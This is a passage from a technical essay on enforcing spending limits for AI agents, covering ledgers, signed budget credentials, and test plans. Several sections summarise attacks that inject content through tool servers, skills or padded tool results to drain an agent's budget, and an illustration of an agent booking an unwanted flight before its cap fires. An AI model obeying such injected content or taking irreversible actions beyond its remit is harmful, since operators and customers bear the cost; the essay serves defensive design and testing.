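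Dembowski also suggests having a separate service sign every receipt, so that a forger needs both keys. To prevent rollback, that service would have to store the last receipt it signed. Otherwise, it would sign a new entry 21 on a shortened log even though it had already signed the original entry 21.

The head can be stored in a database that different people administer, or in a security chip with a counter that can't go down. It shouldn't share a backup with the ledger, because restoring that backup would return both to the same earlier state, so every check would still pass.

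### Comparing the ledger with the bill

The provider keeps its own record of what it charged, and changing the customer's ledger doesn't change that record. If the ledger shows $1.30 and the provider's record shows $9.10, either someone has removed $7.80 of spending from the ledger or the agent has spent money that the ledger never recorded.

The comparison should run in one direction. A ledger that counts the full reservation after an ambiguous outcome will often show more than the customer owes, so the warning sign is

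provider's total > S + R

for the same period. When this happens, the operator should block the run until someone has found the cause. It may turn out to be a stolen key, an outdated price or a billing error by the provider instead of an altered ledger.

The test works only if the agent has its own key or project, since the missing $7.80 would be hard to spot in a bill for the whole team. Even then, if the ledger holds $1.00 for a call that cost nothing, someone could remove up to $1.00 of other spending without triggering the warning. Where the provider offers records of individual requests, matching them by the provider's ID would reveal the removal.

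A raised limit doesn't show up in this comparison, because the agent's extra spending appears in both records. The operator also has to compare the bill with the intended $10.00 limit, using a copy kept outside the ledger.

Since billing data can take a day to arrive, the comparison can't prevent the first overspend. But it doesn't depend on any key, log or counter in the customer's own systems, so it still works when all of them have failed.

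### Budgets in signed credentials

Another approach is to put the limit in a credential that the agent presents with each request. The agent can read the limit, but raising it would invalidate the credential.

Macaroons are the best-known design of this kind. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed them for sharing access to cloud services. A service creates a credential by calculating a tag from an identifier and a secret root key. Anyone who holds the credential can add a restriction, called a caveat, by using the existing tag as the key for the next one:

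tag₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "budget at most $10.00")

tag₂ = HMAC(tag₁, "budget at most $2.00")

The credential contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last tag. A parent agent with the $10.00 credential can add the $2.00 caveat and pass the result to a sub-agent without contacting the service. The sub-agent can't remove the caveat, because that would require tag₁, which it never received. The service has the root key, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request satisfies every caveat.

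Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the root key, so they could also forge one. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a protocol for verifying agents' identities and permissions, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The owner signs a first block with a spending ceiling of, say, $5.00. One agent passes on $0.50 of it to a second, which passes on $0.10 to a third. Verification fails if any block has a higher ceiling than its parent.

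Neither credential changes when the agent spends money. A credential with a $10.00 ceiling before the first call still shows $10.00 after the agent has spent $9.10. Prakash describes the budgets as ceilings for each token, not running balances. The software that verifies a token checks that the amount isn't negative but doesn't add up spending. Prakash leaves that to the system running the agent.

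A signed ceiling also doesn't limit total spending when an agent delegates. An agent with a $5.00 ceiling could give three sub-agents $5.00 each, allowing them to spend $15.00 together. Every credential would pass because none exceeds its parent's ceiling. Prakash reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attempts in a test of six kinds of attack, but none of the six involved exceeding a budget through repeated valid requests. The replay test used expired tokens, and Prakash acknowledges that the protocol doesn't prevent replay of a token that is still valid.

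The service that accepts the credentials therefore needs a protected record of what each one has spent. *Can Adversaries Game Your Economic Firewall?* (2026), a blog post by SatGate, which sells macaroon-based budgets, describes a product that checks spending against its own store before each call and refuses the call if the store can't return a result. The post argues at one point that the credential enforces the budget, but in this product enforcement also depends on the store.

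McGraw's draft comes closer to carrying a balance. Before a service carries out a paid request, it sends the agent a random value. An issuer acting for the agent's owner then signs a statement containing that value, the total limit, the remaining budget, the currency and the intended service. The statement is valid for at most 15 minutes, and the service accepts the random value only once.

These rules stop an agent from reusing an old statement that shows more money. But the issuer still reads the remaining budget from a ledger. If someone has rolled that ledger back to show only $1.30 spent, the issuer will sign a statement that $8.70 remains, and the signature will be valid. McGraw notes that a signature proves who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is true. The issuer must also reserve money when it signs, or it could promise the same $0.90 to two services.

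A signed spending limit is useful when several organisations have to recognise it, or when a parent agent needs to restrict a sub-agent without contacting a central server. If one company runs both the agent and the ledger, a signed copy adds little because the ledger can already enforce the limit.

### Administrators and compromised machines

All these defences depend on someone or something the operator trusts. An administrator who controls the ledger's database can change the balance, and one who also controls the signing key and the stored head can make the change look genuine. Zhang accepts this for Agent libOS and treats anyone with direct database access as a trusted part of the system.

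An attacker who takes over the machine that runs the ledger has the same powers. If the provider's key is also on that machine, the attacker can call the provider directly without altering anything. A hardware security module signs data without revealing the signing key, so the attacker can't copy the key, but the module will still sign a false ledger if the compromised machine sends it one.

The operator can make such an attack harder by having one person administer the ledger and another the stored head, so that neither can hide a rollback alone. The provider's account limit should also be under a separate login that neither the agent's machine nor the ledger's can use. For an agent with a $10.00 budget, a ledger under a separate account, strict checks on loading and a provider limit are probably enough. Signed logs and separately held heads make more sense when the agent can make large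 purchases, or when the people who run it also have a reason to hide what it spent.

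## What a working budget does not prevent

If the ledger is accurate and tamper-proof, and every paid action goes through it, an agent with a $10.00 budget will spend at most $10.00. It can still do far more than $10.00 of damage, and an attacker can waste the whole budget or tie it up so that nobody else can use it. The limit can also stop useful work just before it finishes.

### Cheap actions that do lasting harm

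Deleting a record or sending a message costs an agent almost nothing. If a request to delete a customer's record takes 100 output tokens, it costs $0.0015 at $15.00 per million tokens. A model can request several tool calls in one reply, so a reply at the agent's cap of 20,000 tokens could request 200 deletions under a single $0.40 reservation. An agent that reasons for 50,000 tokens and uses no tools costs $0.75 and changes nothing in the outside world. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, uses a similar comparison to argue that cost is a poor guide to impact.

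The post also describes a timing fault in many systems, which check the budget when the agent calls the model but not when it runs tools. In the post's illustration, an agent has already booked a flight, emailed the confirmation and closed the support ticket by the time the cap stops it. The cap prevents the next model call, but the customer is still booked on an unwanted trip. Checking the budget before each tool call would fix the timing, and it would stop the booking if the ledger covered purchases and the fare exceeded the remaining budget. It still wouldn't stop the agent from sending the email or closing the support ticket, because those actions cost almost nothing.

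Such actions need a limit of their own. tianpan.co proposes an "action account" with four classes. The limits in the last column are illustrative.

| Class | Examples | Possible limit for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Reasoning, reading, trial runs that change nothing | The money limit only |
| Cheap | Changes to the agent's own files that it can undo | 200 actions |
| Expensive | Messages to customers, payments, changes to a company's main records | 5 actions |
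| One-way | Permanent deletion, dispatching a courier | None without a person's approval |

The program can enforce these limits as it enforces the money limit, by reserving one action before dispatch and counting it as used if the outcome is ambiguous. The post instead proposes linking the two accounts, so that an agent that had used 80 percent of its token budget could no longer send an external email. A run that has used most of its budget may be more likely to have gone wrong, but an unwanted email does the same harm when the run has used only 10 percent, and a fixed count applies in both cases.

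The code that enforces the limit must classify each action from the tool call itself. SatGate warns that an attacker can persuade an agent that an expensive operation is cheap, and the same trick could persuade it that a permanent deletion is routine cleanup. A command line can do almost anything, so the enforcement code should classify it by the worst command it accepts.

Operators can also make some actions reversible. A database can mark a record as deleted and erase it 30 days later, and a mail tool can hold each message for ten minutes. Reversing other actions takes a second action, such as cancelling the flight, which may carry a fee. If the agent has to do this itself, it needs money left after the cap stops its ordinary work. An operator could stop ordinary work at $9.50 and keep $0.50 for reversals.

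This kind of harm falls under excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than is safe. OWASP (2026), a volunteer community that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranks excessive agency third in its list for applications built on language models. The list draws on thousands of real incidents.

### Draining the budget from inside

An attacker who can't raise an agent's spending limit may still be able to make the agent waste its budget. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls this denial of wallet when the aim is to run up charges on a service that bills by use. OWASP ranked unbounded consumption tenth among security risks for LLM applications in 2025, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it sixth for 2026. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes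 an adversary pushing an agent into costly tool calls that use up its budget.

Some attacks make the model reason for longer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that an attack called ReasoningBomb increased token use by 6 to 7 times and that another, ThinkTrap, increased it by 50 to 100 times. A third, OverThink, hides distracting problems in material the model reads. It increased reasoning by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct.

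An output cap limits how much this increase can add to the cost. The $10.00 agent's usual reply has about 2,200 tokens, so a ninefold increase brings it to about the cap of 20,000. The cost per call rises from $0.13 to at most $0.40. The agent then gets 25 calls from its budget instead of 74, and the cap may cut some of them off before the model has answered.

Attacks through tools can get past a cap on each reply by adding more calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls a tool server and makes an ordinary lookup seem to need a long series of steps before the server returns the correct result. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 queries in a simulator. Output increased by up to 658 times, and the smallest average increase for any model and set of queries was about 66 times. Between 76 and 96 percent of attacked queries produced both the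 long chain and a correct answer, so checking answers would miss most of the waste.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, an agent program in real use, with three commercial models and real billing. They hid the attack in a skill, an add-on that teaches an agent how to do a task. Input token use rose by 2.7 to 16.4 times. Some models saved output tokens by writing short scripts to produce the long text the skill demanded, but they still had to reread a growing history. In the most expensive configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $1.01 per request instead of $0.19 and did not return the expected result.

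The attacker can sometimes use a tool that the operator has already approved. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an approved service that later began to return padded results. The padding stays in the history, so the customer pays for it again on every later call. A list of approved tools doesn't prevent this, because the service is already on the list.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied companies that sell agents by subscription and pay for the model calls themselves. A hostile customer supplies a harmless-looking status tool and a harmless-looking request, which together keep the agent checking a condition after it has finished the real work. In one test, the agent made 4 calls with the tool alone and 40 with both, at which point it reached its turn limit. Across five sets of business tasks, the average increase was about 10 times. Every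 attacked run still passed the checks on the original task, and five commercial scanners flagged none of 22 such tools. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and simulated the condition that never settled, so the average does not describe agents in general.

The largest figures from these studies measure different things:

| Study | What the attacker controls | What increased | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
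| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens per query | 658 times |
| Dong and Lu | An add-on skill | Input tokens per request | 16.4 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results from an approved tool | Total input, compared with the first call's input | 14,293 times |
| Yu and colleagues | A tool and a request | Calls to outside software | 93.9 times |

A large proportional increase in cost can still be a small amount of money. The 658-fold increase was in one model's average output, which rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. At $15.00 per million tokens, that is a rise from about a tenth of a cent to $0.86, plus the cost of any extra input. The figure of 14,293 compares a whole session with its first call, and honest sessions also grow by that measure. The 69 attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues could price had a median cost of $0.72 and a maximum of $3.40, while the most expensive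 of nine honest sessions cost $0.025. The experiments limited turns and spending, so such an attack could cost more than $3.40.

A $10.00 limit would not have stopped any of the sessions that Zhang and colleagues priced. A limit of $0.10, four times the cost of the most expensive honest session, would have taken effect in 51 of the 69. To contain draining, an operator therefore has to set the limit close to what the task normally costs. But Zhou and colleagues found that token caps and limits on tool calls bounded the waste without preventing it, because the attack used as much of the allowance as it could.

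The loss also grows with the number of runs. If any visitor to a website can start a $10.00 run, a thousand visits can cost $10,000 without any run exceeding its limit. SatGate warns about attackers who spread spending across many agents or take small amounts over weeks. To counter slow draining, it suggests replacing a lifetime budget of $500 with a budget of $50 a day. That limits the loss on any one day, but a patient attacker could still take $1,500 in a month, three times the lifetime budget. An operator who wants to cap both daily and total losses needs a daily limit and a lifetime limit.

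Watching how fast the input grows can catch padded results early. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run if its input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call. The rule wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 runs with no attack. Combined with limits on total tokens, tool calls and spending, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just under it, as Zhang and colleagues showed with growth of 9,999 tokens a call, and then only the other limits can stop the run.

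The program can also shorten old tool results before sending them to the model again. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents given short summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. When the program deleted the earlier results instead, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases with each provider.

### Reserving money and never using it

A caller can also block a shared budget without spending anything. Suppose several users' agents share the $10.00 ledger and have spent $2.00. One caller, either faulty or hostile, makes eight reservations of $1.00 and never sends a request. The available balance is

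$10.00 − $2.00 − $8.00 = $0

The ledger now refuses every other caller, although $8.00 is unspent.

If unused reservations expire after 60 seconds, money reserved by a caller that has crashed soon returns to the budget. But a caller that is still running can reserve the money again straight away, and eight requests a minute would keep the budget locked all day at no cost to the caller.

A quota for each caller works better. If no caller may hold more than $2.00 in open reservations, the hoarder locks $2.00 and leaves $6.00, enough for fifteen $0.40 calls at once. With k hostile callers and a quota of q, the honest callers can still use at least

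L − S − k·q

Four hostile callers would lock all $8.00, so the quota has to apply to an identity that a caller can't create at will, such as a verified user account. The quota also slows honest callers, because each can run at most five $0.40 calls at once. The ledger must check the quota and the balance in the same atomic step.

OWASP recommends limits on each user's requests and on the number of queued actions. Those limits count requests, so by themselves they would not stop a single $8.00 reservation. The code in front of the ledger should calculate each estimate from the request and reject any inflated figure the caller supplies.

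Expiry conflicts with the rule for safe refunds, because the ledger can release a reservation on a timer only if the program has not sent the request. If callers can mark their own requests as sent, a hoarder can mark eight reservations, send nothing and hold the money until somebody checks the provider's records. Only the component that sends the requests should set the mark, so that a hoarder has to make real calls, which cost money and leave a trace.

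A hoarder can still tie up some money by choosing slow calls that each reserve $1.00 but cost a few cents. Releasing that money before the calls finish would risk overspending, so the quota is the main protection while they run.

### Work that the limit cuts short

A limit can also waste money by stopping a task that was nearly complete. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 long tasks with a fixed limit of $0.10 each. The agent completed 13. The limit stopped nine others, each after the agent had passed nine of ten milestones, so the customer paid for most of the work but got no finished result.

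Under a second policy, the program raised the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 when it had verified progress, and the agent completed 22 of the 24. The larger limits could explain the improvement even without the progress checks. The order of the runs and the share of input read from the cache also differed between the two policies.

Ye and Tan measured the effect of limits on programming work. In their trial, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. The agents attempted each of 70 problems twice, once under a contract and once without one. The contract set a budget of 50,000 tokens and a maximum of three rounds of revision, and the agents received regular notices of what they had used. Without it, they had no token limit and could take up to six rounds.

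| Measure | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90 percent, and the agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. Ye and Tan report that the difference in success is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the contract had no effect on success, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 13 percent of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent to call a difference significant.

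The contract may still have reduced the share of problems solved. If the p-value comes from a t-test, the method Ye and Tan used for tokens, the 95 percent interval runs roughly from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 16. On the same assumption, a trial of this size would miss a real loss of 7 points about two times in three. Detecting such a loss 80 percent of the time would take about 240 problems.

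Another of Ye and Tan's trials suggests that a tight allowance reduces success. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70 percent, while the same model with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit solved 86 percent (p ≈ 0.05). But in a trial with 24 crisis messages, limits cut token use by 23 percent with no significant change in quality. One agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while the version with limits finished.

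Even a real drop in the number of problems solved can be worth accepting. In the programming trial, the contract saved about 2.2 million tokens over the 70 problems, but five fewer were solved, so the saving was roughly 436,000 tokens per lost solution. At the prices in the running example, that is between $1.31 and $6.54, depending on the mix of input and output. The contract is therefore worthwhile if a solved problem is worth $1.00, but its limit is too tight if each solution saves a programmer an hour.

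### Whether it helps to tell the agent its balance

The programming trial can't separate the effects of the notices from those of the limits, because the contract changed both. Average use was only 7 percent of the 50,000-token budget, so the token limit can rarely have stopped a run. The saving must have come mostly from the lower number of rounds, the notices or both.

Other studies that Ye and Tan cite suggest that notices can help. In one, a method called TALE gave models a token budget for their reasoning and cut token use by 68 percent, with less than 5 percent loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that agents did no better with a larger allowance of tool calls alone, but could use the extra calls when they also had explicit information about the allowance. An agent that doesn't know how much of its budget is left can't decide whether to start another search or write up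 what it has found.

Models tend to overrun a budget stated in the prompt. A method called BudgetThinker addresses this by inserting reminders while the model writes and training the model to follow them. Another method, SelfBudgeter, trains the model to predict how many tokens a task will need.

A useful notice gives the available balance and the amount the next action must reserve. Without the second figure, an agent with $0.30 left might plan two more calls at its usual $0.13, but the first would fail because its reservation exceeds $0.30. An agent that learns this one call earlier can use that call to finish its answer. Agents that share a budget need an updated balance before each step, since another agent may have reserved the money since the last notice.

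SatGate describes attackers who tell an agent that its budget is unlimited. If the spending check runs outside the model, the false message can't raise the limit, but the agent may start work it can't afford to finish. The program running the agent should therefore read the balance from the ledger and show it to the agent at every step.

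## Testing whether a budget holds

Documentation may describe a reservation even when the software only checks what the agent has already spent. In September 2026, the software company Orbyt Labs tested runs with a one-cent ceiling. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports that the ceiling stopped them only after estimated use had reached about $0.48 and $0.40. The runs used a subscription, so these estimates may not match what the company paid. The company's protocol had called the mechanism a reservation, which Bartak now says was wrong. A reservation would have refused any action that could cost more than a cent.

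Anyone who has to accept or reject a budget system should therefore cause faults on purpose and check what the ledger does.

### Five conditions to check

The tester should check these conditions after every reservation, dispatch, commit, refund and restart:

1. S + R is never above L.
2. S never falls within a budget period.
3. Each reservation closes exactly once, and R equals the sum of those still open.
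4. Each commit has a matching intent record and outcome record.
5. The ledger and the provider's bill agree within a stated tolerance.

A check at the end of a run can miss a violation. Suppose S = $9.40 and a faulty program admits two $0.50 reservations, which brings S + R to $10.40. If each action then costs $0.25, the run ends at $9.90 and passes the check. Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, avoided this by testing the first condition at every entry in their log. Their simulated agent manages the training of a shirt-folding robot, with a budget in hours of computing time.

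Two of the conditions have exceptions. S can exceed L if an action costs more than its reservation, because the ledger has to record the real cost. The tester should count that as a failed estimate and check that the run blocks. S can fall if the ledger charged a full $1.00 for an action with no outcome record and evidence later shows that the action cost $0.60. That correction needs its own audit record.

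A reservation with an unknown outcome can stay open for days, and this also affects the comparison with the bill. Let B be the provider's bill, U the total counted for actions whose cost is still unknown, and t the tolerance. Once all workers have stopped, the ledger should satisfy

−t ≤ S + R − B ≤ U + t

If three calls lost their replies and each had reserved $0.40, the ledger may show up to $1.20 more than the bill. It should never show less, apart from rounding. A ledger that rounds each cost to the nearest $0.00001 is off by at most half a cent after 1,000 calls, so a tolerance of one cent is enough.

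### A test provider with known costs

Testers can rarely make a real provider fail on request, so most of the tests need a substitute, which can be a small program that returns prepared replies at known prices and keeps its own list of the requests it receives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* used such scripted providers for most of its checks. By the developer's own assessment, the tested program counted each billed request once, as required, but failed 14 of the 30 items on the full checklist.

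The code that checks the five conditions should be separate from the budget system. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a checker that shares no code with the ledger and recalculates every total from saved copies of the databases.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper about running agents under declared limits, describes two ways a check can pass without testing anything. The first occurred in the paper's own system, where the record of which check had run came from the check itself. A budget test would repeat that mistake if it compared S with a total supplied by the same ledger. The second is an empty ledger, which always balances. Each test should therefore require a known number of requests and commits, or a program that did nothing would pass.

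### The test plan

Unless a row gives other figures, each test starts at S = $8.50 with a limit of $10.00, and the action reserves $1.00 and costs $0.60.

| Fault | Expected behaviour | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workers each request $1.00 at the same moment | The ledger admits one and refuses nine | The provider receives a second request |
| The program crashes at each step in turn and restarts | The ledger shows $1.50 available if the program never marked the action as dispatched, $0.50 if the outcome is unknown, and $0.90 if an outcome record exists | More money is available, or the provider receives the request twice |
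| The log rejects the intent record | The program sends nothing and refunds $1.00 | The provider receives a request |
| The log rejects the outcome record | The ledger counts the full $1.00 and the run freezes | The balance returns to $1.50, or another action starts |
| The reply has no usage figures | The ledger keeps the full $1.00 counted | The ledger records a cost of zero |
| The provider doubles its prices during a run | The next comparison with the bill blocks spending until someone updates the price list | The agent keeps spending after the bill has passed S + R |
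| Someone alters or deletes the saved ledger | The program refuses to start | The provider receives a request |
| After 70 calls at $0.13, someone restores the copy saved after ten | The program refuses to start | The program starts with $8.70 available |
| At S = $5.00, the program repeats a reservation under the same key | The ledger returns the existing reservation | R rises to $2.00 |

Crash tests need a provider that can finish a request after the program has given up on it. Zhu and Wang warn that refunding after a timeout can look safe only because the test left out the late completion.

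The tester should also count the requests that reach the provider. In Ma and Wu's simulator, all 240 runs recovered the correct result and total computing time after a crash. But in 30 of them, the program had called its planner a second time. These repeats were free because the planner was a set of rules, whereas a model provider would have charged for both calls.

The repeated-request test needs two versions of the provider, one that recognises idempotency keys and one that does not. The design in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) recovers from a crash by resending the request under its original key. The paper notes that the ledger limits only what it admits, and that the receiving service must recognise the key to stop the request from taking effect twice. If the provider ignores keys, the program should leave the outcome unknown instead of resending the request.

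The price test measures how long the system takes to detect a price change. If every price doubles, the agent may spend up to twice its limit before the system compares recorded spending with billed spending, because billing data can arrive a day late.

If the program knows about the change, it should recalculate what it can still afford. Ma and Wu do this by first setting aside the cost of the final evaluation:

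further steps ≤ (limit − spent − amount set aside) / new price per step

with the result rounded down. Suppose the $10.00 agent has spent $6.00 and needs $0.40 for its final report. At $0.40 a step it can take nine more steps, but at $0.80 it can take only four. Ma and Wu restarted 40 simulated runs with different hardware or step lengths, which changed the cost of a step, and all 40 stayed within their limit.

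Every amount that the system accepts also needs a test with a negative number. Concordat, a Python library that controls which tools an agent may use at each stage, lets one agent give part of its budget to another. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports that version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so giving away −$5.00 from a $10.00 budget would have left the first agent with $15.00. The next version rejects them.

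### Removing the protection on purpose

Version 0.0.3 of Concordat had a second fault. The code that ran the agent ignored an exhausted dollar budget, so a dollar limit set by a developer would not stop the agent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same kind of fault in their own system. All 69 of their ready-made loops declared a time limit. The software validated, displayed and recorded the limit, but checked elapsed time against it only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default stopped it.

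The tests had missed this because they used a demonstration worker that finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds and never came near the limit. Because the limits weren't enforced, the team also hadn't noticed that 65 of the loops set them too low, at 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The median attempt by real agents took 48.3 seconds when the team measured it. Enforcing the limits as written would have stopped every real run during its first attempt.

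For every declared limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues ask which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement. If no test would fail, the limit may be declared but not enforced. For a spend budget, the tester can remove the lock, refund money after a timeout, skip the intent record or skip the checks on loading. Each change should make at least one row of the plan fail. Zhu and Wang tested a version of their ledger that refunded money after timeouts, and their checker caught the fault.

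Tests also need limits that the agent will reach. A limit below the cost of one call shows whether the system refuses a call before sending it, as the one-cent ceiling did for Orbyt Labs. Software that refuses every call would also pass that test, so a second test should set a limit that allows a known number of calls, such as $1.00 for calls that each reserve $0.40 and cost $0.13. If the calls run one at a time, exactly five should go through.

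### How far Khan's tests reach

Khan has published the largest set of live tests of a reserving budget. In the tests that give the strongest evidence, 160 runs at temperatures from 0 to 1.0 produced no overshoot and no wrongful refusal. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate in similar runs still includes rates up to about 2.3 percent.

The range of conditions matters more than that percentage. A higher temperature makes the model's replies vary more in wording and length, so the runs are a fair test of whether the reservation covers an ordinary reply, but they don't test what happens when a reply never arrives.

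Khan also counts 382 live sessions without an overshoot. In some, the software refused work before it began, and in others the agent finished on its own. Only the rest show a budget stopping an agent partway through work that had already cost money. A further 2,628 simulated trials used costs modelled on 30 real runs. Khan presents these as a check of the arithmetic, not as independent observations.

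The trial in the Rig framework is closer to ordinary use. Khan connected the budget with about 40 lines of code and did not modify Rig. The cap held for a single agent, which spent $0.0404 of its $0.05, and for four sub-agents sharing a budget. This shows that the method works in a real framework, though it refused 18 of the single agent's 40 tasks. Khan limits the claim to one deployment with one provider and one workload. In 60 separate trials with sub-agents, neither the total nor any of the 180 individual shares exceeded its limit.

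Khan has not proved that the compiled program keeps spending within the cap. The existing proof applies to an abstract model of the budget, and Rust's ownership checks apply to the source code. A fault in the compiler or the task scheduler could in theory make the compiled program behave differently from both. Khan saw no such failure and estimates that the missing proof would take about 12 person-months. For most buyers, this gap is less worrying than the assumptions about estimates and usage reports, which have already failed in practice.

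Khan's fifteen listed experiments cover the first row of the test plan well. They don't test most of the other rows, because none of them crashes the program, blocks an audit log or alters a saved balance.

### Newer tests of crashes and altered files

Zhu and Wang ran a ledger and a gateway to an outside service as two processes, each with its own database, under a budget of 100 units of money and two calls. They killed the processes just before and just after the important writes. Across ten schedules, in which they actually killed a process nine times, their checker found no violations. They also explored all 16,592 states of a simplified model with a budget of two units, and again found none. Together with Zhang's recovery tests on Agent libOS, this is good evidence that the recovery rules work as designed. In both studies, the researchers tested their own software against cooperative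 test services, so a buyer still has to run the crash tests on the product they are considering.

Not every new ledger has had such tests. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), which proposes a shared limit on the harm a group of agents can do, tested its reservation ledger in memory on one machine, with no saved state and no crash recovery.

Ma and Wu ran the best published test of altered files. They made seven kinds of change, ten times each, including edits to the file that holds the budget and deletion of an entry from the middle of the log. The program stopped in all 70 cases. In ten more cases, they left the last log entry half-written, as a crash might, and the program removed the fragment and continued.

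None of those changes restored an older set of genuine files or cut complete entries off the end of the log. Ma and Wu also acknowledge that someone who can rewrite all the files and recalculate their fingerprints would escape detection. Zhu and Wang recommend an outside record, such as a counter that cannot go down, to detect when a ledger and log have been rolled back together, but did not test one in their experiments.

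### Tests the buyer still has to run

Neither these studies nor Khan's tested what happens when the audit log rejects writes while the rest of the system keeps working. This omission is serious because an agent can end up spending without limit if the system refunds a charge whenever it fails to record the outcome. A tester can easily check for this by removing the program's permission to write to the log, first before dispatch and then between dispatch and the reply, and counting the requests that reach the provider.

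To test for rollback, the tester copies the saved state after ten calls, lets the agent make 60 more, stops the program, restores the copy and restarts the program. If the program accepts the old copy, the buyer should reject any set-up in which the agent can write to the storage that holds the saved state. A system that keeps the ledger where the agent cannot write to it might still be acceptable if the operator has a procedure for restoring backups.

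The published tests also do not show whether the fifth condition holds. Khan's result applies only to the spending that the provider reports, Zhu and Wang used no real provider, and Ma and Wu counted simulated computing time. A buyer can run the missing test, which will cost no more than the budget if the limit holds. The buyer gives the agent its own key and a $10.00 limit, then lets it work until the ledger blocks it. About a day later, when the billing data has arrived, the buyer compares the provider's charge for that key with S + R. A second limit, set at the provider, should cap the loss if the first one fails.
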